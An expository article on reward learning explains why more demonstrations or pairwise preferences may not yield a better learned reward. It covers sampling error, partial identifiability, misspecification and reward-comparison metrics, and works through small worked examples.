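# Why more demonstrations or trajectory preferences do not guarantee a better learned reward

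## Reward learning and three sources of error in a learned reward

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer from human data what an artificial agent should pursue. They produce a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. A second algorithm then trains the agent to maximize the sum of those numbers over time. People use these methods when the rule is hard to write by hand. Most adults can drive, for example, but few could write a formula that trades speed against safety and comfort at every moment.

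Reward learning mostly uses two kinds of human data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers inferred a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Preference-based methods start from judgements about which of two recorded behaviours is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about an hour of such judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

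Whether collecting more data of the same kind improves a bad learned reward depends on why the reward is bad.

### The setting

The agent's world is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, and dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

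A trajectory is a path $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ through this world, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes $R$ as given and searches for a good policy, whereas reward learning has to infer $R$ from the human data alone.

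### Two models of the human

Demonstrations and preferences carry information about $R$ only through an assumption about how people produce them. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally, but people slip. Many IRL algorithms therefore assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who is noisily optimal. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator then picks actions with probability

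$$P_R(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. If one of two actions has a $Q^*$ value 1 higher than the other, a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time and one with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time. The closely related maximum causal entropy model keeps this form but replaces $Q^*$ with a version that includes a bonus for randomising. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the noise matters because it gives every set of demonstrations a positive probability, so the model can treat a clumsy action as a random mistake.

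For preferences the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Let $R(\sigma)$ be the total reward along a short clip $\sigma$. The probability of preferring clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$P_R(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp R(\sigma^1)}{\exp R(\sigma^1) + \exp R(\sigma^2)},$$

so the log-odds of the judgement equal the difference in reward. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and the formula has outlived their set-up. It appears unchanged in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual reward model for language models from it, with whole responses in place of clips.

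Under either model, the learner can fit a reward by maximum likelihood: it looks for the $R$ that makes the recorded data most probable. The probability of a demonstrated trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. After taking logarithms, the transition terms do not contain $R$ and drop out, which leaves

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R \sum_{(s,a)} \log P_R(a \mid s).$$

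The dynamics still matter, because the learner has to work out $Q^*$ for every candidate reward it tries. Comparisons need no such planning step. If $\sigma_k^+$ is the clip the person preferred in comparison $k$ and $\sigma_k^-$ the other one, then

$$\hat R = \arg\max_R \sum_k \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(R(\sigma_k^-) - R(\sigma_k^+)\big)}.$$

Each training step raises the total predicted reward for the preferred clip and lowers it for the other, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite preference.

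### Sampling error, ambiguity and misspecification

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a person judges clips of a cleaning robot, and the true total rewards are 0 for clip Z, 1 for clip X and 5 for clip Y. The person compares X with Z many times, and Y with Z equally often.

Sampling error is the noise that comes from a finite dataset, and it is the error that more data removes. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the person picks X over Z 73% of the time. The estimated gap between the two clips has a standard error of about 0.23 after 100 comparisons and about 0.023 after 10,000. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a general bound on the estimation error of a Bradley-Terry reward model, in terms of the number of comparisons and the flexibility of the model class. The bound assumes that the data come from the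 same distribution on which the reward model will be used.

Ambiguity is different because more data may not reduce it. Adding 10 to all three totals changes none of the predicted answers, so no number of comparisons can reveal the offset. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards for this reason. The offset doesn't affect a choice among X, Y and Z, but the total for a fourth clip, W, that the person never saw could be −100 or +100. Ten thousand more comparisons of X and Y with Z would not rule out either value, and would be less informative than a single comparison involving W. The rewards that still fit the data form the feasible set. If that set contains several different rewards even after unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

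*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) models the data source as a function $f$ of the reward. With infinite data, the learner can determine $f(R)$ for the true reward $R$, but it may return any $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R)$. If $g$ is whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy, this ambiguity is harmless exactly when every such $R'$ also gives $g(R') = g(R)$. A dataset that is good enough for one purpose can therefore be useless for another.

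Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of the human and the real one. Suppose the person in the example answers at random 10% of the time, from inattention. They then choose Y over Z in 94.4% of comparisons, where the Bradley-Terry model would predict 99.3%. A learner that ignores the inattention converges on a gap of 2.82 between Y and Z instead of 5, and a gap of 0.89 between X and Z instead of 1. The large gap shrinks much more than the small one, which is worse than a change of scale because it can change which option the robot chooses. Suppose the robot must choose between X for certain and a 25% chance of Y (with Z otherwise). The gamble is better, with a true expected reward of 1.25 against 1 for X. But the learned reward values the gamble at 0.71 and X at 0.89, so the robot wrongly chooses X.

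More data makes this worse in one respect, because the standard error shrinks while the estimate stays wrong. After 100 comparisons, the standard error on Y's gap is about 0.43, so the true value lies five standard errors from the estimate. After 10,000 comparisons, it lies fifty standard errors away.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the model is wrong, a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate near the available hypothesis closest to the true data distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. The learner's stated uncertainty can also be misleading. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a stated 95% interval can contain the right value at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%.

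A known mismatch can be corrected, as when Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of random answers into their fit. Sometimes the mismatch also shows in the data. If the inattentive person compared Y with X directly, the answers would imply a gap of 2.65, while the other two comparisons imply 1.94, so no set of totals would fit all three. But the wrong model fits the original two comparisons perfectly.

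The mismatch can come from the learner's model of the dynamics rather than from human psychology. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri, 2026) studies a learner that cannot observe the state directly and estimates it with an imperfect dynamics model. The paper's guarantees for a Bradley-Terry reward separate the error caused by limited preferences from the error caused by the fixed dynamics model, and more preferences reduce only the former.

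### Who breaks the tie

When many rewards fit the data equally well, the data cannot determine which of them an algorithm should return. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that, in IRL with an optimal demonstrator, even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every condition the demonstrations impose, because it makes every policy optimal. Maximum-margin methods rule this out by looking for a reward under which the expert beats other policies by a clear gap. Maximum-entropy methods select the explanation that matches the expert's behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over all compatible rewards instead of selecting one, but Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that it had only worked in small, simple environments.

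With neural networks, much of the tie-breaking is implicit. In the cleaning example, a penalty on large rewards might put clip W near zero, while an unpenalised network would give it whatever value it extrapolates from X, Y and Z. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Its test world had two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner one. The agent that supplied the clips mostly stayed inside, so the data barely constrained the reward outside. Single networks sometimes gave spuriously high rewards there, and many new agents trained on them ended up with almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures in that environment, without more human judgements.

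### What counts as a better reward

Claims that more data "improved" a learned reward can refer to at least five different measurements.

The easiest check is accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of new judgements that the reward model predicts correctly. It covers only behaviour like that in the test set. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that optimising a reward necessarily moves the agent away from such behaviour, and the reward may no longer be accurate where the agent ends up.

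Another measure is distance from the true reward, which researchers can compute in benchmarks where they know the true reward. Subtracting one reward from the other measures this poorly, because doubling every reward changes no decision yet produces a large difference, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance instead. EPIC removes potential shaping, which is any added term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a function $\Phi$ of the state. Such terms cancel along a trajectory and leave optimal behaviour unchanged. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. A distance of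 0 means that the rewards agree up to shaping and scale on those transitions, and 1 means that they are exact opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, as long as the transitions used to compute it include those the optimal policies would make. The value of this guarantee is disputed. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define regret differently, and show that under their definition EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. Their alternative gives both bounds, but it depends on the environment's dynamics, a dependence EPIC was designed to avoid.

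Regret is the true return lost by following the policy trained on the learned reward instead of the best policy. It can be zero in the training environment even when the learned reward is badly wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C above B. In training, the agent correctly goes to A. Regret in a new environment has to be measured separately, because if A becomes unreachable, the same agent goes to C, the worst option. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the standard demonstrator models, the ambiguity in the reward is harmless in the original environment, but robust transfer to a new one is not guaranteed.

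The remaining test is to freeze the learned reward and train an agent on it from scratch. Many methods train the reward and an agent together, and that agent's success may depend heavily on the course of that joint training. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in a maze where a point has to get round a wall to a goal, and in a second maze with the wall moved. They used only synthetic training data, generated from the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

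| Reward | EPIC distance, random-policy transitions | EPIC distance, random and expert transitions mixed | Return of agent trained alongside | Return of fresh agent | Return of fresh agent, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward on states | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
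| Adversarial IRL, reward on states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" (hand-built decoy) | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Agents trained alongside the two IRL rewards perform as well as agents trained on the true reward, but fresh agents trained on the IRL rewards fail. Fresh agents also fail with the decoy, which matches the true reward except that it is larger near one rarely visited state. Yet the decoy has a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than the preference-based reward does when the transitions come from a random policy. These results come from single algorithms in one small task, so the table is weak evidence that preferences beat demonstrations in general, but good evidence that the choice of measurement can reverse a ranking.

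The measures can move in opposite directions as training grows. McKinney and colleagues trained the original agent in a simulated running task for between 1 million and 8 million steps, holding the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the original agent scored higher on the true reward, but fresh agents trained on the frozen reward scored lower. McKinney and colleagues think this probably happens because a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about how to progress from bad running to good. They did not see a significant effect of this kind in their small grid environments.

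How well a fresh agent performs after training on a learned reward also depends on how long it trains, so a good score may not hold with more training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), fresh agents trained on corrected, frozen rewards improved with extra training in a pandemic simulation but got worse in a glucose-monitoring one, where they trained for far longer than the agents used during the correction.

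## Why any number of demonstrations can fit many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal. In the easiest version of the problem, the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy, and the expert never makes a mistake. There is no sampling error in this case, but many rewards still fit the policy. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue for the field.

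Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, so that $R$ is a vector with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert's expected return from each state is then $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. All actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so they differ only in where they lead. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when $a_1$ leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action does:

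$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Each row compares the expert's action with one alternative in one state. If $R$ is zero everywhere, every row becomes $0 \ge 0$, so this reward fits any policy. A constant reward also fits any policy, because it makes every next state equally valuable.

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay or go to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. The expert goes to B and stays there. For candidate rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expert's policy gives B a value of $10r_B$ and A a value of $r_A + 9r_B$, so the policy is optimal in both rooms exactly when $r_B \ge r_A$. The pairs $(r_A, r_B) = (0, 1)$, $(0, 1000)$, $(-5, -4.9)$ and $(3, 3)$ all satisfy this condition, and more demonstrations from this expert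 would not rule any of them out.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the inequalities geometrically. If any reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives, then infinitely many do, even counting all rescalings of a reward as one. They also show that when the learner has to estimate the dynamics, on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples are enough to find one of these rewards, given $n$ states, $k$ actions and a fixed margin between the expert's actions and the rest. More data therefore helps the learner find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether that reward is the true one.

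*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent with zero reward is indifferent to everything, so it may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore have to misclassify some agents with goals as indifferent.

### What an optimal policy leaves open

Ng and Russell's condition covers one kind of expert and one kind of reward. Skalse and colleagues extend the same reasoning to other kinds, using their function $f$, which maps rewards to data. If two rewards have the same value of $f$, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and neither can anything computed from it. For example, if two rewards have identical $Q$-functions, no policy computed from the $Q$-function can distinguish them.

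To describe a group, Skalse and colleagues list the changes to a reward that keep it inside the group. Their Theorem 3.2 does this for an optimal expert, now allowing the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state. A reward $R'$ is in the same group as the true reward if there is some function $\Psi$ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

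with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under the true reward. Here $\Psi$ is the value function of the new reward.

The theorem shows how to construct rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Each state can have any value. Each of the expert's actions then gets the reward that makes the two sides equal, and every other action gets any reward lower than the one that would make them equal. In the two rooms, with both values set to 0, leaving A and staying in B must each earn 0. Staying in A and leaving B could each earn −0.001 or −1,000, because an expert who never makes mistakes provides no evidence about how bad they would be.

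Strictly, the theorem applies to an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability. This assumption excludes the zero reward in the two rooms, because under that reward both actions would be optimal everywhere and the expert would sometimes stay in A. Without the assumption, an expert may always choose the same one of several equally good actions, so the zero reward fits again.

### What a noisy expert adds

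A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses a suboptimal action more often when its $Q^*$ value is closer to that of the best action. The frequency of each mistake therefore measures the gap in $Q^*$ between the two actions, which the learner can't determine from an optimal expert's behaviour. These frequencies rule out the zero reward, under which the expert would choose every action equally often. If the learner knows $\beta$, they also fix the scale of the reward. If not, doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ produces the same behaviour.

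Theorem 3.3 identifies what is left: redistribution over successor states and potential shaping. The result is the same for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy experts.

Redistribution over successor states is any change to the reward that keeps the average reward of each action in each state the same, averaging over where the action leads. Suppose that going from A to B worked only 90% of the time. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has an average of 0, as does +1 for success and −9 for failure. So does −1 for success and +9 for failure, which pays the robot to fail. Rewards for transitions that cannot happen are completely free. By Theorem 3.1, even a learner who knew the exact $Q$-value of every action would face this ambiguity. The equation that links rewards to $Q$-values,

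$$\mathbb{E}_{S'}[R(s,a,S')] = Q_\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S',A'}[Q_\pi(S',A')],$$

involves the reward only through its average.

Adding a potential shaping term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, to the reward changes neither optimal behaviour nor the behaviour of a noisy expert. Along a trajectory starting in $s$, the discounted shaping terms sum to $-\Phi(s)$, so every action in $s$ loses the same long-run value, $\Phi(s)$. The expert's choices depend only on differences in value between actions in the same state, so they stay the same.

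For the two rooms, set $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$.

| Room and action | True reward | True $Q^*$ | Shaped reward | Shaped $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 8.1 |
| A, go | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| B, go | 1 | 9.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 | −0.9 |

Under the true reward, staying in B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going from A to B and staying there is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and waiting one step in A first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Going from B to A and straight back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Under the shaped reward, staying in B is worth 0. Going from A to B is worth 9, all received on the first step, and waiting one step first is again worth 8.1. Going from B to A and straight back is worth −9 + 0.9 × 9 = −0.9.

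In each room, the better action's $Q$-value is 0.9 higher than the other action's under both rewards. An expert with $\beta = 1$ therefore takes the better action 71% of the time, and one with $\beta = 5$ takes it 98.9% of the time, whichever reward is the real one. (The maximum-causal-entropy expert uses different $Q$-values, but the gap in these rooms is also 0.9.) Every set of demonstrations therefore has the same probability under both rewards.

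But the two rewards describe different goals. One rewards time spent in B. The other gives a fixed reward for arriving in B, subtracts the same amount for leaving, and gives zero reward for staying. Setting $\Phi(B) = -10$ produces an even stranger reward, with 2 for staying in B and 11 for leaving it. The expert still prefers to stay, because returning from A now has a reward of −9.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large this ambiguity is by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward on states and actions consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which leaves one free number per state. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert they give all the solutions in closed form:

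$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}[v(S')].$$

Any function $v$ will do, and each choice gives exactly one reward, with $v$ as its value function.

In one experiment, a learner received the expert's exact policy and the exact dynamics of a random world with 10 states and 5 actions, then fitted a reward from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the expert's action probabilities, with errors on the scale of 1 in 10,000, but did not match the true reward. Statistical error can't explain this, because the learner had full information. When the learner also received the expert's policy under a second discount factor, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant.

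### States the expert never visits

All of this assumes that the learner knows the policy. In practice it sees trajectories, which show the policy only in the states the expert visits. In theory this hardly matters for noisy experts, because they take every action with some probability. Unlimited trajectories therefore eventually cover every reachable state and, by Theorem 3.4, the only additional unknowns are the rewards of unreachable transitions. But this coverage can take a very long time, since an expert with $\beta = 5$ takes an action worth 4 less than the best one about once in 485 million opportunities.

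For an optimal expert, the loss is much larger. Suppose a ladder leads from room A to an attic, and the expert never climbs it. The attic could give a reward of 100 per step, making it worth 1,000 to a robot that stayed there. The expert's behaviour would still be optimal if climbing were worth less than the 9 from going to B, which requires a reward for the climb below 9 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −891. The behaviour would also be optimal if the attic gave −100 per step and the climb had no penalty.

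Theorem 3.6 generalizes this. Rewards in unvisited states are essentially unconstrained, except that the rewards for transitions into them may have to be low enough that the expert still has no reason to go there. A learner who assumes that rewards depend only on the state can rule out slightly more rewards. Under that assumption, the reward can't penalize the climb alone, so the attic can't be worth more than B, though it can still be arbitrarily bad.

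### When the ambiguity does no harm

Someone who only wants a robot to do the expert's job in the expert's house can reasonably ignore this ambiguity. In the two rooms, the robot goes to B and stays there whether it optimizes the true reward or either shaped version. The same holds for all three kinds of expert in any fixed environment, where, in Skalse and colleagues' terms, computing an optimal policy tolerates the ambiguity. If the model of the expert is right, the main worry for such a user is sampling error, which more demonstrations do reduce.

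This reply is good, but whether it holds depends on the robot's circumstances. A robot that starts in the attic will stay there under one of the rewards above and try to leave under the other, though both fit an optimal expert's demonstrations perfectly. The guarantee can also fail if the dynamics change.

The robot also has to find an optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues note that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often don't find one. A learned reward of −1 for staying in A, −1,000 for leaving B, and 0 for the other two actions fits an optimal expert's behavior. But it reverses the ranking of two badly trained robots that start in A, one that never leaves and one that switches rooms at every step. Under the true reward, the first earns 0 and the second about 4.7. Under the learned reward, the first earns −10 and the second about −4,737.

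Demonstrations from a noisy expert whose rate of mistakes is known don't have this problem, so in this respect they are more informative than a perfect expert's. The rewards that fit them differ only by shaping, which shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, and redistribution, which doesn't change it. Every reward that fits therefore ranks all policies correctly in that environment.

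The purpose of the reward also matters. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a reward only has to produce the right behaviour, from attempts to find out what a person wants. For the second purpose, the learner is supposed to discover whether the person likes being in B or likes arriving there.

### Picking or weighting rewards

To pick a single reward, Ng and Russell proposed maximizing the total margin between the expert's actions and the next-best ones, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the size of the rewards, with a cap on how large any reward can be. In the two rooms, with a cap of 1, this rule gives −1 for A and +1 for B whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. Above 2, it gives zero for both. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty.

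*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) maximises the gap in expected reward between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. This avoids the zero reward, for which the gap is zero, but it can't detect shaping, because shaping changes both policies' returns equally. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the closed-form solution above and uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. Such priors may be sensible for many tasks, but they would not distinguish the true reward from the shaped one in the two-room case, because each has two non-zero entries out of four and both have rank 1 as tables of states by actions.

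Maximum-entropy IRL maximises the entropy of the expert's behaviour, which selects a policy to attribute to the expert when many are compatible with limited data. It also rules out the zero reward, because it predicts random behaviour under that reward. But it doesn't identify which of the rewards that produce the selected policy is the true one, and by Theorem 3.3 all the shaped versions remain possible.

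Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly choose a reward by setting $v$ to a constant, which treats the expert as looking only one step ahead. With $\beta = 1$ and $v = 0$, the two-room expert gets a reward of −0.34 for going from A or staying in B, and −1.24 for the other two actions. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly but doesn't reflect that B is a better place than A. How far the criticism applies depends on the formulation, since Cao and colleagues also note that the usual trajectory model agrees with a far-sighted expert when the dynamics are deterministic.

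The learner can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the shaped reward in the table, which gives 0 for staying in A and 9 for going. For a noisy expert with known $\beta$, the assumption can leave only the true reward plus a constant. Cao and colleagues show that in deterministic environments, this happens exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second.

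Even when the reward depends only on the state, demonstrations may not identify it. Suppose a courier must return to the depot after each customer, and the discount factor is 0.9. Adding 9 to the reward at the depot and subtracting 10 at every customer changes none of the courier's choices, because the two changes cancel over each trip from the depot to a customer (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). No number of observed deliveries will therefore show whether the courier likes the depot or the customers. The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false. Demonstrations sometimes reveal this, since many policies are not optimal for any state-only reward.

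In Bayesian IRL, which assigns probabilities to rewards, demonstrations change the relative odds of two rewards only if one makes the data more probable than the other does. The true and shaped two-room rewards always make the data equally probable, so if the true reward starts out three times as likely as the shaped one, it stays three times as likely after any number of demonstrations. Arora and Doshi describe active versions that use the remaining uncertainty to choose the states in which to ask the expert for more information. This can fill in states where the learner has too little data, but the expert's answers come from the same policy, so the odds between these two rewards stay at three to one. The method does still represent the ambiguity, provided that the prior gave both rewards some weight.

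## What unlimited trajectory preferences leave undetermined

No set of demonstrations could separate the true two-room reward, which gives 1 for every step in B, from the shaped one, which gives 9 for arriving in B and nothing for staying. But a person's choices between two one-step clips can separate them, if one clip shows the robot staying in B and the other shows it staying in A. Under the true reward, the clips are worth 1 and 0, so a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the B clip 73% of the time. Under the shaped reward, both clips are worth 0, so the person picks each one half the time. A hundred answers are usually enough to tell the two rewards apart.

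Preferences can therefore reveal things that demonstrations can't. How much they reveal depends on which behaviours people compare and how they make mistakes, even if the learner has unlimited answers and an exactly correct model of the person.

### Clips and complete runs

Skalse and colleagues consider clips of any length that can start in any state. By their Theorem 3.8, noisy comparisons of all such clips determine the reward of every transition that can happen. The proof compares a single transition with an empty clip, which has a return of 0. If $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the transition, then

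$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a transition that the person prefers to nothing 88% of the time has a reward of 2.

People usually compare two clips of the same length, so adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally and leaves the preferences the same. This is harmless in tasks that always last equally long, but Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that it can reverse the goal of a task that can end early. A robot that gets a reward of -1 per step until it reaches an exit will hurry there. If every reward goes up by 2, the robot gets +1 per step and avoids the exit for as long as it can. In their grid worlds, the standard method performed very badly with both synthetic and human preferences unless they corrected for this.

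Knox and colleagues also point out that one-step clips carry no information about the discount factor. Such clips might show that one reward is 3 and another is 1, but not whether 3 in ten steps is better than 1 now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later reward is worth 1.05 now, but with $\gamma = 0.8$ it is worth only 0.32. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows $\gamma$.

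People can also compare complete runs of a task. If the robot always starts in A, these comparisons again cannot distinguish the two-room rewards. Shaping lowers the return of a complete run by the value of $\Phi$ in its first state, and $\Phi(A)$ is 0, so every run has the same return under both rewards. Adding runs that start in B would help distinguish them. Starting in B and staying there has a return of 10 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one, while starting in A and going to B has a return of 9 under both. The person would prefer the run that starts in B 73% of the time under the true reward, but only about once in 8,100 comparisons under the shaped one.

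In general, noisy comparisons of complete runs do not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions or rule out shaping in which $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state (Theorem 3.9). Seeing the exact return of every run would add only the constant offset shared by all returns, because the learner can already compare every run with one fixed reference run and work out the difference in return from the error rate. The learner still could not rule out shaping in which $\Phi$ is 0 in every starting state (Theorem 3.7).

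*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that the comparisons determine the return of every run up to a shared constant, and therefore the optimal policy. As with demonstrations, the remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

The comparisons must link all the items, but they don't have to cover every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the fitted Bradley-Terry values are unique up to one constant if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If people only compare poems with poems and programs with programs, no number of answers will determine the value of a poem relative to a program.

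These results also assume that a single number captures everything the person cares about. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that two runs are incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. With one objective and a varied enough set of pairs, its version of the Bradley-Terry model leaves no further ambiguity in a reward that is linear in known features. With three or more conflicting objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers. The sum of the objectives is still identified, so a robot can maximise that sum despite this ambiguity, but a designer who later wants to give safety more weight may not know which part of the learned reward represents safety.

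### Why perfect answers can reveal less

Suppose a task has three outcomes, and a person ranks them without making a mistake. The outcomes could be worth 0, 1 and 3, or 0, 2 and 3. The person gives the same answers in both cases, however often anyone asks. Now suppose the robot must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than the middle outcome under the first reward and worse under the second.

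If a person made mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, their preferences would resolve the ambiguity. The table shows how often such a person, with $\beta = 1$, picks the better outcome.

| Pair | Noisy person, rewards 0, 1, 3 | Noisy person, rewards 0, 2, 3 | Perfect person, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle against worst | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Best against middle | 88% | 73% | 100% |
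| Best against worst | 95% | 95% | 100% |

Perfect answers reveal only the order of the outcomes (ordinal information). An imperfect judge's error rates also reveal the size of the gaps between outcomes (cardinal information), for the same reason that a noisy expert's mistakes do. With unlimited data, a less reliable judge can therefore be more informative than a perfect one.

By Theorem 3.10, even perfect comparisons of clips never determine the scale of the reward. In the worst case, they leave open any change that keeps the transition rewards in the same order and keeps zero rewards at zero. The three outcomes are an example of this worst case if the robot receives one reward and then nothing more.

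In other environments, the way rewards add up reveals how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues describe a world with one state and two actions, worth 1 and $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the first action twice gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once, so a perfect judge calls the two a tie. Every reward that fits must preserve this tie, so only the scale remains unknown.

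Even in deterministic tasks, error-free preferences can fail to determine the best behavior. Knox and colleagues construct such tasks, in which short clips hide a route's total penalty. For example, suppose a robot can leave a building by a shortcut with a penalty of 2, or by a longer route of two steps with equal penalties. If people compare single steps, they prefer each step of the longer route to the shortcut whether the penalty per step is 0.5 or 1.5. But the longer route's total penalty is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the robot should take it only in the first case.

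Comparing complete runs would solve that problem, but noiseless comparisons of complete runs still don't fully determine the reward. By Theorem 3.11, they leave undetermined at least everything that noisy comparisons do, plus the reward's scale. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons leave even more undetermined in some environments, but don't characterise everything they leave undetermined.

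### What the mistakes depend on

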